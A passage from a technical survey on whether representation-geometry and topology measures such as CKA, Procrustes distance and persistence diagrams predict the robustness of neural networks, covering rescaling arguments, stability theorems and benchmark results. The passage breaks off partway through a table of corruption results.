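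Measures of movement have the same problem. If noise shifts the second coordinate of every point by 0.2, the normalized displacement is 0.1 in the original network and 0.2 in the stretched one, although the noise changes no output in either. Even the distance to the boundary depends on scale. If we instead stretch the first coordinate by ten and divide its readout weights by ten, every point is 10 from the boundary rather than 1, but the network is no more robust.

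With enough units, a network's representations can be rearranged almost arbitrarily without changing its outputs. If $N$ representations are linearly independent, which requires at least $N$ units, an invertible $A$ can map them to any other linearly independent arrangement of $N$ points. (This may require an extra linear layer before the readout, since ReLUs cannot produce negative values.) A measure that is invariant under every invertible $A$ would give all these arrangements the same value, so choosing such a measure does not solve the problem.

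Conversely, networks with the same geometry can behave very differently. If the original four points stay fixed and the boundary moves from 2 to 2.9, accuracy is still 100%, but the B points are now only 0.1 from the boundary, so a much smaller disturbance can cause an error. If the readout instead uses only the second coordinate, with a boundary at 0.5, accuracy falls to 50%. The silhouette is 0.53 in all three cases because it does not depend on the readout.

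These examples rule out a general law connecting one layer's geometry to robustness. Trained networks could still show a correlation between the two, because training may favour some equivalent versions of a network over others.

### Which solutions fix the representation

Mathematicians can describe the whole set of equivalent networks only in simple cases. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, do so for networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear step:

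$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x, \qquad h = W_1 x$$

A linear network with one hidden layer can compute only what the single matrix $W_2W_1$ could, but its hidden representations can still vary. The analysis covers every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible squared error on the training data, regardless of the training method.

Rescaling by an invertible matrix produces some of these solutions. Others arise because the inputs may vary in directions that are irrelevant to the task, or never vary in some directions. The first layer can pass irrelevant directions to the hidden layer as long as the second layer cancels them. It can treat directions absent from the training data in any way, since they do not affect the training error.

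Braun and colleagues distinguish four types of solution. In the table, $X$ is the matrix of training inputs, and the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Solution | What it minimises, besides training error | Hidden-layer similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | fixed by the training data |
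| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | fixed by the training data |

The similarity matrix contains the dot products between all pairs of hidden representations. When the training data determine this matrix, the representations can change only by rotation or reflection, which preserves the distances between them. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific. They call representations task-agnostic when the similarities depend on the particular choice of weights.

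They illustrate the difference with sixteen items, such as a pea, that the network must place in a hierarchy of categories. In one least-squares solution, the hidden representations of the items form the outline of an elephant, yet the network performs the task perfectly. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar representations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the representations reflect both the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs.

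This freedom affects comparisons between networks. In simulations, Braun and colleagues moved small networks at random through the set of solutions and tested how well linear regression could predict one network's hidden layer from another's. Prediction accuracy depended mainly on the types of solution, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Correlations between similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably when either network was task-agnostic. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden layer soon became inaccurate, while the network's own output stayed the same because its second layer changed along with the first. Representation drift after retraining is therefore weak evidence of lost function unless the readout has stayed fixed.

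### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Robustness to input noise might be expected to favour well-organised representations. For these linear networks it does not. Add independent random noise $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to each input value. The error becomes

$$W_2W_1(x+\xi) - y = (W_2W_1x - y) + W_2W_1\xi.$$

When the error is squared and averaged over the noise, the cross term vanishes. The noise therefore adds $\sigma^2\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ to the expected squared error, and this term depends only on the product of the two matrices. Least-squares solutions make the norm of this product as small as possible, so they are the most robust to input noise. But they leave the hidden layer's similarity matrix almost arbitrary, so networks with very different similarity matrices can be equally robust to input noise.

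Good performance on new data does not determine the representation either. Braun and colleagues derived the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset, and these can also be task-agnostic.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. With random errors $\Xi_1$ and $\Xi_2$ in the two matrices, the output is

$$(W_2+\Xi_2)(W_1+\Xi_1)x = W_2W_1x + \Xi_2W_1x + W_2\Xi_1x + \Xi_2\Xi_1x.$$

The hidden activations $W_1x$ multiply the errors in the second layer, and the second layer's weights multiply the errors in the first, so a robust network needs small activations and small second-layer weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss depends on the weights only through $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$, which minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. Only those solutions are optimal, and their representations are task-specific.

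A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows the trade-off. Let the first weight be $a$ and the second $1/a$, so that the output always equals the input. For an input of 1 and small, independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each weight, the expected squared error is close to $\sigma^2(a^2 + 1/a^2)$. This is $2\sigma^2$ when $a$ is 1 and about $100\sigma^2$ when $a$ is 10, although the two networks compute the same function. The tenfold stretch also makes the output more sensitive to weight noise. It leaves the output unchanged only because the readout weight on the second coordinate is exactly zero, and any error in that weight now has ten times the effect.

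Hidden-layer geometry is therefore a more plausible guide to robustness against weight changes than against input changes. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, is a practical example, although its rounding errors are not independent random noise. The theorem also assumes noise whose size does not depend on the weight it alters. If the noise were proportional to each weight, the one-unit network would have the same expected error for every value of $a$.

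A task-specific representation also does not guarantee robustness to weight noise. The second layer can have large weights on hidden directions that no training input activates. These weights don't change the representations or the training outputs, but they make the network more sensitive to errors in its first layer. Measuring only the hidden layer would not detect this sensitivity.

### Tests with ReLU networks

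No such complete description exists for non-linear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs on the MNIST digits, starting from small random weights. The networks learned task-specific representations, in which images of the same digit had similar activations.

They then altered one network's weights until the hidden activations of 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The optimisation kept the predicted digit the same for every training image. This requirement is looser than the one the rescaling construction meets, because the class scores and the predictions for other images could change.

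A stricter test used four alterations that preserve the network's output exactly on the original data:

- **Scaling** multiplies a unit's incoming weights by a constant and divides its outgoing weights by the same constant.
- **Nuisance units** have random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
- **Duplication** copies a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies.
- **Input-null changes** alter first-layer weights only in directions that never occur in the data, such as the brightness of a pixel that is black in every image.

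Each alteration was tested with added noise on networks from eight random starts. Input noise caused extra errors only after input-null changes, because it can brighten a pixel that had always been black. The other three alterations made no difference, as the rescaling argument requires.

Under weight noise, the pattern reversed. Test error rose faster in the scaled, nuisance and duplicated networks than in the originals, while input-null changes had no effect. Duplication did less harm than the other two because the errors in the copies partly averaged out. With almost no noise, all the networks had about the same test error. The linear results therefore also held for a small non-linear classifier, at least for these alterations.

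Braun and colleagues made these alterations deliberately, and training may rarely produce similar ones. They note that gradient descent often seems to favour solutions with small norms, which would make task-specific representations more common in practice. If so, geometry could still correlate with robustness across trained networks.

### What the stability theorem bounds

Persistent homology comes with a theorem that sounds like a promise of robustness. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, prove a general form of it, which extends an earlier result for finite sets of points. For two sets of points $X$ and $Y$ with Vietoris–Rips persistence diagrams $D(X)$ and $D(Y)$,

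$$d_B(D(X), D(Y)) \le 2\,d_{GH}(X,Y).$$

Here $d_B$ is the bottleneck distance, the largest mismatch between bars under the best pairing. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance $d_{GH}$ uses a matching between the points of the two sets. It is half the largest change between the distance separating two points and the distance separating their matches, under the matching that makes this largest change as small as possible.

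Suppose a disturbance moves each representation by at most $\delta$. By the triangle inequality, the straight-line distance between two points changes by at most $2\delta$. Matching each point to its disturbed version then gives $d_{GH} \le \delta$, so the diagram changes by at most $2\delta$. The bound cannot be improved in general, because if two points each move $\delta$ directly away from each other, the bar that ends when they merge grows by exactly $2\delta$. In the earlier six-point example, no point moved by more than 4, so the bottleneck distance could not exceed 8, and its actual value was 4.

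The theorem does not bound changes in the network's answers. A point 0.01 from the decision boundary can cross it by moving 0.02, which changes the diagram by at most 0.04. Larger movements can also go undetected. If all six points flip sign, the diagram stays the same and every answer becomes wrong. A small change in the diagram therefore does not show that the points have barely moved. The theorem guarantees only that small movements of the points produce small changes in the diagram.

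Scores computed at a fixed threshold don't have this stability. In the original six-point example, neighbouring points within a class are exactly 1 apart, so at a threshold of 1 each class forms one cluster. Moving the point at -4 to -4.01 puts it 1.01 from the point at -3, which splits class A and lowers homogeneity from 1 to 0.83. The bars of the persistence diagram change by only 0.01. A trivial disturbance can therefore lower homogeneity sharply, particularly when there are few points.

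### What a guarantee requires

To guarantee that an answer will not change, we need to know how far the representation is from the boundary and how far a given change in the input can move it. The first quantity is the margin $m(x)$, the distance from $h(x)$ to the nearest surface where the chosen class ties with another. The second is a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that $\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert \le L\lVert x'-x\rVert$ for all pairs of inputs. The answer then cannot change as long as

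$$\lVert x'-x\rVert < \frac{m(x)}{L}.$$

For example, if the margin is 1 and $L$ is 4, no change to the image smaller than 0.25 can alter the answer. Silhouette scores, purity and persistence diagrams measure neither the margin nor $L$. They describe where the representations lie relative to one another, but the guarantee depends on the readout and on how the network responds to images outside the probe set.

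Using both the margin and the Lipschitz constant $L$ removes part of the scale problem. In a layer with a single unit, multiplying the activation by ten increases both tenfold, so the guaranteed radius stays the same. But stretching a coordinate that the readout ignores can increase $L$ without increasing the margin. In the example, $L$ could rise from 4 to as much as 40, reducing the guaranteed radius to 0.025 even though the network's true robustness has not changed. A small guaranteed radius may therefore mean only that the bound is loose.

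*Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to classifiers whose inputs are persistence diagrams. If no class score can change by more than $K$ times the distance between two diagrams, the predicted class stays the same for any diagram closer than $M/(2K)$ to the original, where $M$ is the gap between the original's two highest scores. The factor of 2 is needed because the highest score may fall while the second-highest rises.

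An experiment by Agerberg and colleagues shows how a classifier can be unstable even when the persistence diagrams it receives are stable. On ORBIT5K, a benchmark of point clouds, a standard network for persistence diagrams called Perslay reached 84.4% accuracy. Attacks within a bottleneck distance of 0.00001 reduced this to 27.4%. One likely reason is that an attacker can add any number of very short bars, which barely change the bottleneck distance but may greatly affect the network. A network built to have a known Lipschitz constant was less accurate, at 79.6%, but they could guarantee that accuracy against attacks within the same distance, and 74.6% within a distance of 0.1.

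The comparison understates the difference, because an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and a guarantee gives a lower bound. However, the attacks altered the diagrams directly, and the altered diagrams may not correspond to any real point cloud. Such guarantees are also hard to obtain for ordinary networks, whose overall Lipschitz constants are typically very large and hard to compute.

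### Two networks that draw the same skull

The constructions above were deliberate, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a large internal difference between networks that had reached the same output by different routes. Each network draws a picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning its colour, so a single image shows the network's output for every pixel position. Each hidden unit's activations can also be displayed as an image.

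Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from fifteen at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated the networks behind the chosen pictures and sometimes added new units. The researchers selected a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and converted each evolved network into an ordinary layered one without changing its computation. They gave the same layered architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 steps, the trained network's skull looked identical to the evolved network's.

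The two networks' hidden units differed. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network had irregular patterns through twelve layers and became symmetric only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured, because separate mechanisms produce what could be a single regularity, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another.

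The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved networks, this could make the skull wink, open its mouth or swing the apple's stem. In the trained networks, it mostly produced distortions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases as representations that are equivalent in their outputs but differ under intervention.

This fits the finding that networks with equal outputs can respond differently to changes in their weights, but it does not show that the evolved networks are more robust. Kumar and colleagues judged the changes by whether they made sense to a person, not by the size of the error, and a wink alters the skull's pixels just as a distortion does. They chose the sweeps in the paper to be representative while showing both methods at their best, and they published the full set.

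Kumar and colleagues address several objections. One is that looking at individual units may miss a tidier structure that a rotation of the layer could reveal. They applied principal component analysis, which rotates the activations to align with their directions of greatest variation, and found only slightly more order in the trained skull. Varying the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of rotation, still produced distortions. These checks do not cover every unequal stretch described above.

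Networks with only ReLUs also had disorganised hidden units, so the disorder does not require the unusual mixture of activation functions, including sines and Gaussians, that the other networks used. Its cause is less certain. In earlier work that the paper cites, evolving networks towards a fixed target picture produced larger networks than the original Picbreeder ones, so pursuing a fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

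It is also unclear whether the result applies to large models trained on varied data. Each network learned a single picture, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once. In their language model examples, GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one general method of adding, or enough separate methods to cover the common cases, and we cannot tell which from correct answers alone.

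The most basic objection is that the difference doesn't matter if the output is right. For robustness to input changes, this holds to the extent that the networks' outputs match, since every pixel of the picture is an input and the internal disorder isn't visible in any of them. Kumar and colleagues reply that representation matters when a network has to learn or create something new, and cite the weight sweeps as evidence. A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), proposes adding a term to the training loss that rewards the regular activation patterns seen in Picbreeder networks. Researchers could then train pairs of networks to the same accuracy, one with this term and one without, and test whether the more regular ones adapt better to a new task.

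## Tests of the measures themselves

Many different geometries can produce the same outputs, so a structural measure is useful only if it tracks function in the networks that training produces. Researchers can check this much as doctors evaluate a diagnostic test. The measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and hardly respond to changes that don't (specificity).

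### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) examined CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. PWCCA is a form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, along which the inputs' positions correlate most strongly. PWCCA takes a weighted average of these correlations.

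One test of specificity compared copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, that differed only in the random seed used for training. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. CKA and Procrustes did better, although Procrustes distinguished layers only when they were four or five apart.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and trained a linear probe to classify sentence sentiment from the remaining components. They counted the damage as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two seeds. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance was 50%.

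| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA misses so much because it gives great weight to high-variance directions. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the readout uses only the second. Deleting the second unit removes all the information the readout uses, yet CKA between the original and altered layers is 0.99995. The Procrustes distance, after scaling both versions to the same size, is 0.10 out of a maximum of 1.41. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces the difference between the two measures to a squaring step in CKA, which makes a component's effect grow with the square of its variance.

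Topological measures may have the same weakness. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the deletion test on image classifiers and included representation topology divergence (RTD), which compares the topology of two point clouds. RTD detected the damage only after 96% of the components had been deleted, compared with 99% for CKA and about 90% for the paper's proposed measure.

Ding and colleagues then turned these tests into a benchmark. They collected a set of representations and took the one with the highest accuracy as a reference. For each of the others, they recorded its difference in accuracy from the reference and its dissimilarity to the reference according to the measure being tested. The measure's score is the rank correlation between the accuracy differences and the dissimilarities.

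| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | question-answering probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
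| Training seed (image classifiers) | CIFAR-10-C | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

Procrustes was the most consistent of the three measures, close to the best on most rows. The HANS result is the most encouraging for robustness research because geometry on familiar data carried some information about accuracy on unfamiliar data. The representations came from ordinary sentences, while HANS contains sentence pairs that mislead models relying on shared words. Accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60% across the networks, which made the differences easier to detect.

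The last three rows are the challenge set, on which Ding and colleagues concluded that every measure failed. The evidence that none beat chance is clearest for the numerical test, where the correlations were not statistically significant at most layers. The CIFAR-10-C row bears most directly on robustness. Across 100 classifiers, 14 layers and 19 corruptions, a network's distance from the most robust network was almost unrelated to how much less robust it was. This doesn't rule out a link to robustness for measures such as the silhouette, which describe one cloud and need no reference network.

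### Twenty-four measures and no winner

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, six tests, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of the tests check whether dissimilar representations go with different accuracy or different individual predictions. Three check whether networks trained the same way score as more similar than networks trained differently. The training differs in the share of random labels, the reliability of a planted shortcut, or the amount of augmentation (training on altered copies of the data). The sixth checks whether layers score as less similar the further apart they are.

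No measure was consistently the best. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. Jaccard similarity, a little-used measure of how much two networks agree on each input's nearest neighbours, ranked first for vision models. Topological measures did worse overall than measures based on alignment, pairwise similarity or neighbours.

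The augmentation test is the closest to a test of robustness. On ResNet18s trained on 100 ImageNet classes, CKA scored 0.90 out of 1 at separating groups with different augmentation, and RTD scored 0.57. On BERT, they scored 0.61 and 0.38. However, separating the groups is easier than ranking networks by performance. Among ResNet18s that differed only in their seed, the highest correlation between any of the 24 measures and differences in accuracy was 0.36.

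Small choices in preparing the data also mattered. Two of the 24 measures are Procrustes distances that differ only in whether the analyst first scales each point cloud to the same overall size. In the random-label test on BERT, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled version scored 0.86.

### Moving one point

CKA can fall almost to zero when nothing relevant has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that this happens when any group of points, even a single point, moves far enough.

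Take $n$ representations with a mean of zero, stored as the rows of $R$, and make a copy in which only point $j$ moves, by a distance $c$. As $c$ grows, the copy comes to consist of one remote point and a tight bunch of $n-1$ others. Its centred similarity matrix contains the term $c^2uu^\top$, where $u$ is $1-1/n$ in position $j$ and $-1/n$ everywhere else. All the other terms grow no faster than $c$, so this one dominates. In the formula for CKA the factor $c^2$ then cancels, which leaves

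$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{u^\top RR^\top u}{\lVert RR^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert u\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert h_j\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}.$$

The middle factor is the ratio of the moved point's original squared length to the average squared length, and PR is the participation ratio of the original cloud. With 10,000 points, a moved point of average length and a participation ratio of 9, the limit is 0.0003, although the other 9,999 points have not moved. In the example of six points on a line, sending the point at -3 far to the left lowers CKA to 0.11, even though every point is still classified correctly and none is closer to the boundary.

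With 10,000 points, though, the moved point would have to travel about 58 times the typical length of a representation before CKA fell to 0.7. A single ordinary point is unlikely to move that far, but shifting a whole class can have the same effect over a much shorter distance. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and shifted one class away from the boundaries of a linear classifier fitted to that layer. CKA fell quickly towards zero, while the linear classifier still got more than 90% of the images right.

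CKA can be low even without a shift. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes two networks that hold the same two features. One copies the first feature to $M$ units and the other copies the second to $M$ units, so the CKA between them is $2M/(M^2+1)$, or 0.20 for ten copies. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that noise irrelevant to the task can also suppress CKA between otherwise identical representations.

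High CKA values are no more reliable than low ones. Davari and colleagues retrained a classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike, and 85.4% after they made them look different. It was also 85.5% when they made the table of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree. They made these changes deliberately and note that some may not arise in many applications. But when the retraining raised CKA, it did so by moving part of one class away from everything else, which is the kind of shift the theorem covers.

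### Similarity by chance

Unrelated representations don't have a CKA of zero. If we shuffle one network's inputs so that each representation is paired with a random one from the other network, the expected CKA is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1\,\mathrm{PR}_2}}{n-1},$$

a classical result that Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, apply to neural networks. For 200 images and two participation ratios of 50, this is 0.25. The debiased CKA in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) corrects the inflated scores that occur when units outnumber inputs. CCA is unusable in that case because invertible linear maps do not affect it, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

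In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer a correction that works for any similarity measure. The analyst shuffles the pairing many times (they used 200 shuffles in their simulations), recomputes the score each time, and takes roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold $\tau$. A score $s$ below the threshold becomes zero, and a higher one becomes $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, so that perfect similarity is still 1. If a study reports the best match among all pairs of layers, the analyst also repeats the search for the best match within each shuffle, because deeper networks have more pairs and so more chances of a high score.

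Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable. They used 1,024 captioned images to compare 204 pairs of models, each with one vision model and one language model. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap, the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same calibration for all its measures.

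Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about overall geometry. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and they found that the threshold for a best match depends on the layer with the highest chance level, even if a different layer produced the match. Across the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the best match changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to -0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance and prepared the data as in the original 2024 study, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four families they tested. Calibration also hardly changed debiased CKA. Some of these families have only three sizes, too few for a significant trend, but the calibrated best match is clearly weak evidence that global similarity is absent.

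Calibration solves only part of the problem for robustness studies. It is worth doing because an attack can change a cloud's participation ratio, and with it the chance level of CKA. But a network's clean and attacked representations will nearly always be more alike than randomly paired ones, so a calibrated score above zero shows only that the attack has not erased all relation between them, which is very weak evidence of robustness.

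**What CKA and neighbour overlap ignore.** Neighbour overlap depends only on the ranking of distances from each point. Shi and colleagues show that if all distances have the same order in two networks, their neighbour overlap is perfect however unevenly one network stretches those distances, while CKA can be close to zero. CKA is insensitive to small rearrangements that change which points are neighbours.

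Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA can both stay high when a point becomes misclassified. In the earlier example of six points on a line, shifting all of class B left by 3.5 puts its points at -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The point at -0.5 has crossed the boundary at 0 and is now misclassified. The overlap is still 1, because every point keeps the same two nearest neighbours, and CKA is 0.98.

### Splitting a layer in half

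Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, proposes a measure called Shesha that needs neither labels nor a second network. It estimates whether different units of a layer contain the same geometry:

1. Divide the layer's units at random into two halves.
2. For each half, compute the cosine distance between every two inputs.
3. Take the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.
4. Repeat with new random halves (Raju uses 30) and average the results.

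A score near 1 means that the same inputs are close together in either half of the units, while a score near 0 means that the halves have little in common.

Raju compared Shesha with CKA in 2,463 configurations of encoders, from vision and language models to protein data and recordings of neurons. In 1,278 of them, the representation had gone through a change such as added noise, a random projection or the removal of some units. CKA measured how similar the result was to the original, Shesha measured the result's internal consistency, and the two had a correlation of 0.75. In 948 others, Raju had re-expressed the representation in terms of its leading principal components, and the correlation was -0.47. (The remaining 237 were unaltered encoders, with a correlation of 0.33.)

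Most of the negative correlation probably comes from the change of coordinates, not from compression. With 300 principal components, the vision representations had a CKA of 0.97 with the originals, while Shesha fell from 0.73 to -0.14. Keeping more components lowered Shesha further, the opposite of what we would expect if lost information were the cause. In a separate demonstration, Raju rotated a representation onto its principal axes without discarding anything. CKA stayed at 1.000, but Shesha dropped from 0.903 to nearly zero. Before the rotation, many units may each carry a bit of every feature, so any half of them is a fair sample. That is no longer true afterwards, because each axis carries something that no other axis does.

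Raju treats this dependence on coordinates as intended, and it is reasonable when the question concerns the units themselves, as in pruning. But it means Shesha can't be a general measure of robustness, since a readout that rotates along with the representation gives exactly the same answers. Raju's results are consistent with this. Across 170 vision models, Raju tested whether higher Shesha on clean images went with a smaller loss in estimated linear-probe performance under the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. After controlling for clean performance, the correlation between Shesha and the loss was -0.03 on CIFAR-100 and +0.26 on CIFAR-10, where models with higher Shesha lost slightly more.

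Shesha does predict something narrower, how much a linear probe's accuracy depends on which units it uses. Raju trained probes on random halves of the units, and accuracy varied less from half to half in models with higher Shesha. This held on five of six datasets after Raju controlled for how well the representation suited the task.

### Seeds, samples and projections

Rerunning a clustering algorithm from new random starts shows little about whether the representations are stable. In the sonar survey, Horsley and colleagues found that k-means gave almost identical clusters from different starts, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.996, even though the representations were so unstable that clusters from different passes over the same seabed hardly matched.

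A linear probe on the same representations still detected coral well, ranking a random coral patch above a random patch without coral 93% of the time. The single direction that the probe used was three times as reliable across passes as the whole representation, which explains how accuracy can stay high when the clusters are not stable. Even so, the probe's decisions about individual patches agreed between passes only slightly more than independent decisions of the same accuracy would have. Accuracy therefore reflected neither the failure of the cluster structure nor the instability of the probe's decisions.

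Restarting k-means is also no substitute for retraining the network with a new seed. For this reason, Ding and colleagues used the difference between networks trained from different seeds as their threshold. If a disturbance changes a representation less than a new seed would, that distance alone is weak evidence of damage.

**Sample size.** *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 ImageNet images, about ten per class. A version of CKA that gives more weight to close neighbours was slightly more variable, even with 30,000 images. Many studies of cluster structure use 200 to 2,000 images, usually with fewer classes.

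Neighbour overlap depends on sample size in a more systematic way, because adding samples brings each point's ten nearest neighbours closer to it. Shi and colleagues compared vision and language models on growing sets of images. For the same networks, the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The scores became comparable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images, at least with 10 or more neighbours.

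**Distance.** Analysts routinely scale each vector to length 1, but whether they first clip extreme activations can reverse the result. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that the correlation between model size and CKA with vision models was 0.70 with clipping and -1.00 without it. For neighbour overlap, the correlation was 0.84 with clipping and -0.92 without it.

**Projections.** Two- and three-dimensional plots necessarily distort some representations. At most three points can be equally far apart in a plane, and at most four in three dimensions. If a network's ten class means are all equally far apart, as neural collapse predicts, any two-dimensional plot will therefore show some classes closer together than others.

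Principal component plots are orthogonal projections, so they can shorten the straight-line distance between two points but never lengthen it. A gap in the plot is therefore a real gap in the full space, but an overlap may be an artefact. Non-linear methods such as M-PHATE don't guarantee this, so gaps in their plots need checking too. CKA is not a safe way to confirm that a projection is faithful, because in BERT's last layer, the deletions that CKA did not detect removed most of the probe's advantage over chance.

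### What to check before believing a structural claim

A claim that noise, an attack or compression has damaged a network's internal structure deserves belief to the extent that it passes these checks:

- The measure responds to damage known to matter. Deleting components that the readout needs is an easy test.
- It responds much less to changes known not to matter, such as a rescaling of ReLU weights that leaves the network's output the same.
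- The change is larger than the difference between networks trained from different seeds, and it recurs in several of them.
- It is larger than the variation between probe sets of the same size and class balance, with the threshold or number of neighbours fixed beforehand.
- For a similarity score, shuffled pairs provide the chance level. If the analyst picked the best layer, the shuffles repeat the search, and the result also holds at a layer chosen in advance.
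- Removing the few most distant points doesn't reverse the result, and neither does a second measure with different weaknesses, such as neighbour overlap alongside CKA.
- The measurement comes from the full representation, not from a plot of it.
- The same images also have a reported accuracy and distance to the boundary, computed with the readout that the network actually uses.

A claim that the structure predicts robustness has to pass one more: the score must improve on predictions from clean accuracy and confidence.

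## Experiments that disturb the input

The most direct way to test whether representational structure can degrade while a trained network's answers stay the same is to alter its inputs and measure both the structure and the answers. Because the weights and the readout stay fixed, a rescaling of the units cannot explain a difference between the representations of clean and altered inputs.

### Noise and corrupted images

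Athreya and Rosen added five kinds of noise to a probe set of 200 CIFAR-10 test images. They ran the noisy images through two networks they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-10: the vision transformer from their other experiments, tuned on 5,000 images, and a ResNet-50, tuned on 15,000. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel, here with a standard deviation of 0.1. Salt-and-pepper noise turns 10% of the pixels black or white.

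| Noise | Transformer accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 89.5% |
| Speckle (grows with brightness) | 94.5% | 59.0% |
| Uniform | 93.0% | 76.0% |
| Gaussian | 91.5% | 63.0% |
| Poisson (imitates photon counting) | 89.5% | 10.0% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 62.0% | 10.0% |

With 200 images, each image accounts for half a percentage point of accuracy, so the transformer classified nine fewer images correctly under Gaussian noise. The ResNet-50's 10% accuracy is equal to guessing.

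Athreya and Rosen then examined how the images joined into clusters in the transformer's last encoder layer as the distance threshold rose. Under Gaussian noise, the classes stayed apart at small thresholds but merged sooner than with clean images. Under salt-and-pepper noise, most classes had already merged into one component by the second stage of the diagram. Athreya and Rosen conclude that topology shows the damage in more detail than accuracy does.

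Their evidence for that conclusion is weak. Ranking the two kinds of noise by the diagrams gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and the diagrams have no purity or homogeneity scores. Some of the reported overlap, such as that between cats and dogs, comes from two-dimensional principal component plots, which can make separate groups appear to overlap. The ResNet-50 results are similar. Its clusters had almost vanished under salt-and-pepper noise, where its accuracy was at chance, but were still partly visible under Gaussian noise, where its accuracy was 63%.

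Athreya and Rosen report scores for a second experiment, which used one corruption from each of the four families in CIFAR-10-C at severities 1, 3 and 5. They averaged the results over three probe sets. Their "global purity" and "per-class purity" are, respectively, the purity and homogeneity defined earlier, since the classes are equally large.

| Corruption and severity | Accuracy | Homogeneity | Purity | Components |
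|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 33 |
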